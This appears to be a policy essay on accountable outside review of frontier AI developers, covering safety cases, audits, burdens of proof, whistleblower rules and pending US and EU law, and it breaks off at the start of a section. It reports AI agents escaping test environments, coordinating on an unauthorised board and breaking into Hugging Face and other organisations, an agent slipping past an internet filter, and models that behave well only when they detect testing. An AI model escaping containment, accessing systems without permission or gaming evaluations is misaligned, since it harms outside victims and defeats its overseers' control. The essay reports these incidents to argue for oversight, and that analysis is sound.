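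The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, showed that a model can cause harm before it is released. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents in the test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model, running with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

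Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. The behaviour had begun in May, more than two months before the attack on Hugging Face, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. OpenAI was also slow to recognise its part in the attack. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) notes that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

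In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. This is reassuring for customers, but it means the company was monitoring its public products more closely than an experiment with a stronger, less restricted model.

Outsiders could have known before July that such an attack was possible, because in April Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had published a test in which an Anthropic model completed a simulated 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts. But OpenAI's agents had been escaping since May, and outsiders had no way to know this because OpenAI had told nobody outside the company and had not understood the problem itself. A review that began only when a company proposed to release a model would have missed both the escapes and the attack.

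OpenAI did let outsiders investigate afterwards. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent a total of six days at its offices. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, apart from the removals noted in its report. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the two months of missed warnings.

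METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. If someone who studies AI risk professionally was surprised, the public had little chance of foreseeing it.

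Anthropic had a similar problem to OpenAI's. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The public therefore learned of the breaches about three months after the first one. In September, Anthropic published a review of four incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* links to its own coverage, which traces faulty test set-ups at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to a single outside firm, Irregular. If that is correct, three companies whose mistakes seemed separate shared a weakness that none of them could have discovered by copying the others.

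Moving a dangerous test from a company to a public body does not make it safe, because government testers have had accidents too. In October, AISI published a study of an incident in its own testing, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on).

### The pauses

OpenAI stopped work voluntarily several times. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it later wrote in *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI responded by ending that run and pausing all other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US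 government websites over the summer. Soon afterwards, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's results in internal tests.

The pauses set developers back, so they are evidence that a developer can put safety before its schedule. That evidence is limited, though. Most of the pauses followed an incident, and the next serious incident came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. OpenAI also said it would resume the work it had paused in September once it was confident in its new safeguards, which left the company to decide when it had met that condition.

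Before the announcements, the public could not have known that training was unsafe enough to stop. People learned of the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper report, and could not have compared the model's test results with those of earlier models that OpenAI did release. If OpenAI had released Astra, outsiders might never have heard about the worrying results.

### Whether Anthropic kept a model from British testers

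In early September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving AISI access, although comparable American organisations had received it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that TNW had not verified the story, and Anthropic gave no public reason.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later confirmed the main fact in a letter to a parliamentary committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had made clear at the time of release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". His statement is much stronger evidence than anonymous officials' claims in a newspaper because it comes from the institute itself.

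The reason is less certain. According to Politico, the White House asked both Anthropic and OpenAI not to share the models they launched on 22 September with Britain until American officials had tested them. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1 to a similar request, and cites The Telegraph as reporting that the US government later changed its position. If that is right, Anthropic was following its government's wishes rather than avoiding scrutiny. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Britain's AI minister said in October that AISI was testing the latest models. He did not list them all, so his statement does not show whether they included Mythos 5.1.

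Outsiders could have known that AISI's access was voluntary and might end, but not whether it had tested a particular model, because the government would not always say. In January, a minister who was asked which companies had given AISI early access replied that the government does not give a running commentary, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). American testing was not fully open either. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had declined to publish its security framework for AI, and that groups on the left and right asked it to do so.

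Losing an outside tester matters even when the developer is competent. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that giving government testers deeper access helped them find more sophisticated weaknesses.

### The case for private judgement

Developers have a strong claim to make these decisions themselves. Their staff built the systems, watched them train and can run a new experiment the same afternoon. Visitors cannot match that in six days on site. A regulator who overrules developers will sometimes be wrong, and that mistake would affect every company at once, whereas a rival who saw things differently can correct a single developer's mistake.

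A company that releases a model to a few customers and then to more also learns things it could not learn in a laboratory. It discovers failures while they are still small, and society has time to prepare. If companies instead kept their systems private until they had perfected them, the public might meet a far more powerful model with no experience of weaker ones. But gradual release would not have helped with the Hugging Face attack, because the main model behind it had never been released to customers.

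A careful developer may also do good just by competing. Suppose that a careful company's system carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's carries 3%. If the careful company stays out, the total risk is 3%. If it competes and the rival drops out, the risk falls to 1%. But if both go ahead, and their risks are independent, the total rises to almost 4%. With these numbers, the careful company reduces the risk only if it has at least about a one in three chance of displacing its rival. It might also help by setting a standard that customers come to expect or by sharing safety methods. A company that defends its work on the grounds that it displaces more careless rivals should be able to say which ones, and why it thinks so.

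These are good reasons to leave most technical decisions with developers and to be wary of reviewers who know less than they do, but they are weaker reasons to keep the evidence private. Engineers keep their expertise when they explain a system to someone else, and a company that has paused for good reasons can safely publish most of them.

### Being right and being able to show it

Two developers could each correctly predict that releasing a powerful model would cause no harm, one because it understood its system thoroughly and the other because it misread its tests and was lucky. Their records would look the same from outside. To tell them apart, someone would need to know what each company expected before the release, which results would have made it stop, and whether any of its staff disagreed.

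Roger Boisjoly, one of the *Challenger* engineers, was right about the danger but could not prove it. The burden of proof should therefore fall on the people who want to go ahead, not on those who want to stop.

A developer may be right that its system is safe even if it cannot show this. Its engineers may have a feel for the system that they cannot put into words, as experienced doctors sometimes do about a patient. But a patient can choose a doctor, ask for a second opinion or refuse the operation. The people exposed to an AI company's decision can do none of those things, so they cannot tell beforehand whether even an honest assurance is correct.

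## Setting up an accountable review

An outside review lets someone check a developer's assurance before other people have to live with the results. The review is *accountable* if it follows known rules and someone outside the company can demand reasons, check the evidence and impose consequences. It is not accountable if the company listens to invited experts and then releases the model regardless, without explaining its decision to anyone.

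### What starts a review

A law can require a review when training uses more than a set amount of computation, when a model reaches a certain ability, when the company takes a step such as releasing the model, or when something goes wrong. Existing laws rely heavily on computation. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European Union's threshold. The act places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Since computation is a poor guide to danger, Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, expect regulators to keep adjusting the threshold.

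Reviews most often fail by starting too late. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face had never been on the market. A voluntary code of practice under the Act calls for signatories to assess risks earlier. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

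A fuller list of triggers would include the start of a very large training run, the first internal use of a model with tools or internet access, its release, any major change to it, and any escape from a test environment. If the regulator publishes a register of reviews, outsiders can compare it with the launches and incidents reported in the news. A serious incident with no matching review means the list of triggers is incomplete.

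### What the developer discloses

Reviewers need the results of tests for dangerous abilities, a description of the safeguards, a record of past incidents, the company's plans for using its AI internally and the level of risk it considers acceptable. Publishing all of this could help attackers and competitors, but if only the regulator sees it, the public has to trust the regulator instead of the company. A reasonable compromise is to give reviewers everything and the public a summary, with a list of what the company left out and why. SB 53 does part of this. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of material they removed, justify removing it and keep the original for five years.

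A company can also mislead by choosing which results to report. If it runs fifty tests and reports only the forty it passed, every statement in its report may be true. Medical researchers had the same problem with drug trials, and now register many trials before they begin. An AI developer could register its tests and pass marks with the regulator beforehand, and outsiders could then look for tests missing from the results.

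Governments can be secretive too. The White House has a voluntary framework for testing AI models but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore cannot tell what testers looked for in a model that has been through it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that such important systems should not depend entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

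### The safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts with a claim, for example, that a model offered through the company's website will not help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The developer then divides it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to check.

In most safety cases for AI, the developer uses some mixture of three arguments: the model is unable to do the harm, safeguards would stop it, or it would not try. Inability is the easiest to test, but developers lose this argument as models improve. The claim that a model would not try is the hardest to support, because a model that recognises when it is being tested may behave well only then.

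Long arguments are weaker than they look. If a safety case depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A reader who checks the claims one by one may find each convincing and overlook the 40% chance that at least one is wrong. A second argument of the same strength that shares no assumptions with the first would raise the chance that at least one argument is sound to about 84%. Reviewers should therefore check whether the two arguments share any assumptions.

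A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. They left open about 40% of the hazards they had identified.

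A useful safety case lists its open hazards and the findings that would overturn it. Outsiders can also check whether a company's safety cases affect its decisions. If a company has written a dozen and none has led it to change a model, a safeguard or a release date, it probably made its decisions first and wrote the arguments afterwards.

### Who has to prove what, and how firmly

The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive. Anderljung and Korinek place both burdens on the developer, as regulators do for medicines, aircraft and nuclear power. They think it would be inappropriate to allow every model that the regulator cannot prove unsafe, because the risks are high and companies have far more technical expertise than officials.

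The developer should always have to produce the evidence, since nobody else has it. If the company refuses to hand over a test result, reviewers should be free to assume the result is bad. Before a release, the developer should also have to convince the reviewer. Once millions of people depend on a model, that burden could shift to a government that wants to withdraw the model. The government should then have to give its own reasons, which could include the developer's refusal to share evidence.

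No developer can prove outright that a highly capable model is safe, so the law has to settle for less. Courts do this every day. A civil claim usually succeeds if it is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires much stronger evidence. The standard depends on which mistake would be worse, as in Price's example of the criminal court, and this gives a rough rule for AI. If releasing a dangerous model would be *K* times as bad as holding back a safe one, the reviewer should hold a model back when the probability that it is dangerous is above

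1/(1 + K)

When the two mistakes are equally bad, K is 1 and the cut-off is 50%, as in a civil court. When a wrong release is 999 times as bad, the cut-off is 1 in 1,000. The cut-off is lower for a month's delay than for a permanent ban, because a delay does less harm if the model turns out to be safe.

Nobody can calculate the probability in that rule precisely, so regulators also need a standard they can apply to evidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks for "reasonable assurance" that a plant will adequately protect the public. For AI, a similar standard could require a developer to show four things:

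- It looked for each specified danger with a test capable of finding it.
- It explained every alarming result instead of only repeating the test until the model passed.
- Independent testers failed to defeat the safeguards after a stated amount of effort.
- It can withdraw or restrict the model quickly if it turns out to be wrong.

A model can meet all four conditions and still be dangerous, but an outsider can check each of them. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download can't meet the last one, so a regulator could ask it for stronger evidence on the others. The standard should be in writing before the review begins. If a company or regulator describes it differently after each release, someone is probably adjusting it to fit the results.

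### Who tests the claims

The testers could be the developer's own staff, an auditor it hires, a government institute, a rival company, or evaluators who work inside the developer for months. Anderljung and Korinek ask for testers with a "searching attitude", who hunt for flaws instead of running a fixed list of checks.

Testers who can only type questions into the public version of a model will miss a lot. They may also need a version without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, and records of what it did during training. Sayash Kapoor explains one reason in Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. Earlier tests of AI agents checked only the outcome, such as whether the agent had booked a flight, so they missed mistakes along the way. An agent that broke into the airline's computer to book the flight would pass a test like that.

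A financial conflict of interest can compromise an audit even when the auditor has full access. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting work there. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal, and Congress then restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit.

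The best evidence on how to keep auditors from favoring the companies that hire them comes from pollution inspections. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to about half of 473 factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit than auditors chosen by the other factories, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. An AI model's intentions are harder to measure than smoke, but auditors chosen and paid by an AI developer would have the same incentive to please their client.

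By contrast, the White House accord of September 2026 lets companies choose their own auditors. Six companies promised to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its safeguards. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter standards, but her criticism is correct. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also sets no common testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends the free choice of auditors as a way to avoid the problems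 of government licensing.

Embedded evaluators see more than visiting auditors, but they may come to depend on their hosts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. It pays them, the plant cannot remove them, and it moves them after some years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. Apollo Research's evaluators at OpenAI work under an agreement with the company they are examining, for a four-month term.

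Rival AI companies could also inspect one another. thezvi mentions a prize of $5 million to $20 million, from a fund called SFF, for helping them do this. Competitors have the expertise and a reason to find faults, though they may share blind spots.

An audit report should state who paid for it, what it left out and which requests for access the company refused. It is a bad sign if an auditor has worked for several developers and never published an unwelcome finding.

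### Who decides, and by when

Someone has to decide how to act on the findings. The company can decide quickly and draw on its own knowledge, but it has a conflict of interest. The accord adds an independent committee of the company's board, whose members can overrule the managers but still owe their loyalty to the company. A regulator has no product to sell but may know less and face political pressure.

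The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which evaluates new models, is the federal body best placed to advise an American regulator. But Head Topics, a news aggregator, reports that it has stopped publishing its assessments and has no permanent director. Its budget is only $10 million a year, and its officials have been reporting informally to the White House.

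The rules also have to specify whether a company may go ahead if the reviewer does not finish in time. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day government review of new models but gave the government no authority to approve or block them, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

American merger law offers a middle course. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but if they do nothing, the merger can proceed. To block it, they normally have to go to court. An AI law modeled on this would let harmless releases through quickly and still give officials time to stop a dangerous one, but only if the officials had enough staff to read the files.

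The dates of a review and a launch announcement can show whether the review could have affected the decision to launch. If a company announces the launch to customers before its reviewers have reported, the review probably could not have changed that decision.

### Reasons and appeals

Whoever makes the decision should publish the standard they applied, the evidence they relied on, any serious disagreement among the reviewers, the conditions attached, and what would have changed their decision. A statement that the company "takes safety seriously" and found the risks acceptable doesn't explain a decision, because it could accompany any release. An outsider who reads the reasons for two decisions should be able to tell why one model passed and the other did not.

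Reasons for a refusal matter partly because developers will want to appeal, and they need to know the reasons to do so. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues that the government should have to defend before a judge any attempt to shut down a model, and that a clear definition of catastrophic risk should limit when it can act. It points to a draft law by Anthropic, which sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. SB 53 uses the same figures.

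A court hearing takes time, which is a problem if a model is already out of control. Aviation law avoids this delay by letting the regulator act first. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate immediately in an emergency. If the airline objects, the National Transportation Safety Board has five days to decide whether the emergency was genuine, and the full appeal follows later.

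Many systems let a developer appeal a refusal but let nobody appeal an approval. Over time this pushes regulators towards approval, since only a refusal can lead to a court case. The EU's AI Act partly corrects the imbalance. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the authorities about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the European Commission to a danger. Members of the public have no comparable right under the Act to challenge a release, so an elected official or public advocate might need the power to do it for them.

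### Employees who disagree

An employee is often the only person who knows that a safety case leaves something out. A protected channel would let someone in Roger Boisjoly's position go past their managers to the people making the final decision, and then to an official outside the company if those people do not respond.

SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, to update the employee who raised a concern monthly on the investigation, and to report the disclosures to directors and senior officers every quarter. Employees can also go to California's attorney general or to federal authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Their belief does not have to be correct, which is sensible because employees who had to be certain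 would usually report the danger too late.

SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. Employees have to show only that their report probably contributed to a dismissal, and the company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, had worked on pretraining and might not have qualified. The protections also do not cover an employee who goes to a newspaper. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which now covers breaches of the AI Act, can protect people who go public if the official channels fail to act in time or the danger is imminent.

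Companies can silence people without dismissing them. Until 2024, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the press reported them. thezvi mentions that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October 2026. The dismissals alone do not show retaliation. If a protected channel had existed and kept records, an investigator could check whether any of the three had raised a concern shortly before being dismissed.

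Outsiders can check whether a reporting channel works by asking how many reports it received each year and how many led to a change. If a company with thousands of employees had several serious incidents but received no reports, its staff probably do not trust the channel. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and a quick, fair investigation also protects the people accused.

### After the decision

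A model and the ways people use it can change after its review, so an approval should expire after a fixed period or a major change. Desai describes a new audit for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter.

Deadlines for reporting incidents vary. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. After the November 2026 elections, National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reported that senior House Democrats had asked five AI companies to tell Congress about incidents within 48 hours of detecting them.

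All these deadlines start only when the company notices something. OpenAI's agents had been escaping for two months before the company understood what was happening. Under SB 53, losing control of a model also has to cause death or bodily injury to count as an incident. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have to fit another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A better rule would require developers to report any escape from a test environment.

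In October 2026 three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They include notifying the government and confirming that agents are contained before letting them resume work. The simplest sign of weak monitoring is that the public keeps learning about incidents from the victims.

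### What aircraft and nuclear licensing can teach

Anderljung and Korinek observed in 2024 that building a block of flats in the United States involved more public oversight than building a frontier AI model. Aircraft and nuclear plants face much more oversight. Their makers must show that a design meets the rules before anyone uses it, and the regulator can withdraw permission later. Nuclear regulation also separates permission to build a plant from permission to run it, a useful precedent for reviewing a large training run separately from the model's release.

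But an aircraft certificate covers a fixed design, and engineers know much about how aircraft fail. An airliner's wing must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. No one knows how to build such a margin into an AI model's goals, and a model, unlike a wing, may be able to detect that it is being tested. A model can also do damage during development, whereas an aircraft design is harmless until someone builds and flies it. And although regulators can ground every aircraft of one type, they cannot recall a model that people have copied onto their own computers.

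Licensing does not guarantee independence either. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and did not understand the danger of a new flight-control system. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, before the FAA grounded the plane for 20 months. AI regulators would be even more tempted to delegate, because so much of the expertise is at the companies they regulate.

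### How existing arrangements measure up

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to source code from developers of general-purpose models, and to test the models itself or through independent experts. It can ask a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or recall a model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Act does not require the Commission's approval before a release, so the Commission would often be acting after the model was in use.

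American states have concentrated on transparency. Their new laws require safety plans and incident reports, and Illinois's SB 315 adds safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). California followed SB 53 with laws that created a process for validating AI auditors. Validation helps a company or regulator find a competent auditor, but it does not require an audit.

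| Arrangement | Can an outsider see the evidence? | Can an outsider demand reasons? | Can an outsider stop or delay a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can. The public sees much less | Yes, the Commission can, backed by fines | Yes, the Commission can restrict or recall a model, usually after release |
| California, SB 53 | The public sees plans and release reports, with redactions. The state also sees incident reports | In part. Companies must justify redactions and major changes to their plans | No |
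| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | A validated auditor can, when there is an audit | The auditor can ask | Not through validation alone |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Auditors can | Auditors can ask | Not through an audit alone |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The public sees plans. The state also sees incident reports | In part, through the state's regulator | No |
| White House accord | An auditor chosen by the company can | Only the company's own board committee | No |
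| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | Embedded evaluators can, within agreed limits | They can ask, but the company decides whether to answer | No |

The accord may have more force than the table suggests. The Cato Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish companies that break their public promises. But the accord is one page long and its promises are general, so a breach would be hard to prove. The commission's chairman also helps lead the president's new Super Intelligence Force, whose stated purpose includes keeping America ahead in the technology.

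### Congress after the November elections

Before the elections, a bipartisan group of senators worked on a bill that would have created a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the draft in mid-September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

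Democrats then won both houses of Congress. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in June with support from both parties. It would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The power over internal use would fill the largest gap in existing laws. But the Secretary would have to find that a catastrophe was imminent, so the government would bear the burden of persuasion in the cases where evidence is hardest to get.

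Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, has been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Senate's commerce committee, wants independent audits before release. At an event on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, criticised a federal proposal to override state AI laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His own bill in Utah would protect employees who disclose problems.

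None of these federal proposals had become law by early December. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. But from January 2027 the new committee leaders will be able to subpoena documents and testimony from AI companies without passing a law, although they cannot use subpoenas to stop a release.

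## Keeping scrutiny in proportion to the risk

A power to suspend a model, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, goes much further than a duty to publish test results. In their May 2026 essay on extraordinary intervention for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they favour transparency but oppose most limits on what companies may release.

### The case against extraordinary intervention

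The essay is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praises the idea that AI is a normal technology and agrees that it fits the evidence on jobs so far, but asks what would follow if it were wrong. He writes that cars changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets, whereas AI may learn to build better AI. He also argues that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers did not foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor read him as thinking that this could justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

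Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it has three features:

- It acts on harm that people anticipate, not harm that has already happened.
- It limits people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A ban on releasing a model burdens its maker and its honest users in order to stop a few criminals.
- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

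A measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification. Precaution can still be right, but it is harder to defend when a less restrictive measure would deal with the same danger.

A disclosure law does fairly well on this test. It applies before any harm occurs, but it restricts developers only slightly, and a legislature can pass it in the usual way. The second feature also depends on the kind of danger. A developer is only indirectly responsible if a criminal misuses its model, but it is directly responsible if the model escapes its control, and in that case a rule that limits the developer is not extraordinary in this respect.

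Narayanan and Kapoor's practical objection is that restrictions on AI would take great effort and soon fail. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was feasible only because enriched uranium is hard to make. AI has no such bottleneck. They estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for longer than that would have to control who may publish a model, who may use one and perhaps where researchers may work. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

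They also point to earlier scares. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. The US government also restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later administrations removed those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. These cases show that governments can misjudge a new technology, but informed people did not fear that the technology itself might escape control in any of them.

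In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, as a matter of principle, a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as the disputed estimates of extinction risk. They write that some opponents of California's failed 2024 AI safety bill were companies protecting their interests, but that others, in their experience, thought the state was exceeding its authority by acting on premises these opponents did not share.

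The same principle can support a duty to disclose, because the people exposed to a risk can also demand reasons. A person can reasonably reject both the claim that AI will probably kill everyone and a company's assurance that it will not, and anyone who does has good grounds for asking to see the evidence.

### What resilience can do

Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Under this approach, a government strengthens likely targets of attack rather than trying to keep a dangerous tool from everyone.

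For cyberattacks, this means finding and fixing flaws in the software of hospitals, schools and power grids. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, yet they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. To guard against biological weapons, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so these measures work whether or not the attacker uses AI.

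Resilience takes time to build. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that 15-year-olds could bring down large shopping sites in the early years of the internet, before defences improved. They also admit that the US federal government is bad at the patient work across many agencies that resilience requires, which is one reason politicians are tempted to issue a single order to a few companies instead.

They accept a good deal of oversight and support transparency rules, audits, incident reports, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. They regard voluntary government tests before release as only mildly extraordinary, because the tests can give defenders time to prepare. Their position is therefore compatible with most of the duties that make up extraordinary scrutiny, as long as a failed test does not automatically lead to a ban.

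### Whether resilience answers loss of control

The May essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss loss of control in *AI as Normal Technology*, where they call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative risk*, meaning that its true probability may be zero and further research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. If misalignment is a risk of this kind, the sensible response is to measure it, and outsiders cannot do so without access to the developers' systems.

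Narayanan and Kapoor give two main reasons for doubting that a misaligned system would cause a catastrophe. The first is that organisations do not hand important decisions to untested software. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly, an organisation would stop using it long before putting it in charge of a factory. The second is that good defences work against both criminals and misaligned systems.

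The attack on Hugging Face weakens the first reason. OpenAI had not put the agents in charge of anything important, and no customer had decided to trust them. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, stress that the summer's incidents all took place during research and testing, so customers' caution could not have prevented them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three recent incidents at Level 2 of the institute's scale for loss of control, because models got past their boundaries and acted on real systems without permission.

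The second reason held up better. Hugging Face cancelled stolen credentials before OpenAI asked it to, and the attack did not become a catastrophe. But according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), Hugging Face had to report the break-in to the FBI without knowing who was responsible. Although a victim can repair its own systems, only the developer can stop the agents at their source.

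Resilience, like repairing ordinary software, depends on people surviving the first failure. We can reasonably expect that with phishing, power cuts and most epidemics, but not with a system that could defeat every defence at once. Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals might make such a system harder to control. They favour spreading powerful models widely, including through open release, and acknowledge that this could be a mistake if superintelligence arrives. They advise governments to be cautious and ready to change course.

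*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defends the normal-technology view "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. In a September 2026 note on Substack, Narayanan wrote that people can keep control as long as they remain involved at enough points in the process. A closed loop, in which AI builds better AI without them, could end that control. He thinks such a loop would be a better target for regulation than the computing power used in training. A regulator could see one forming only from inside the company, so even a leading critic of extraordinary intervention has given a good reason for scrutiny.

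### The side effects of oversight

Critics also argue that oversight does damage of its own, in four ways.

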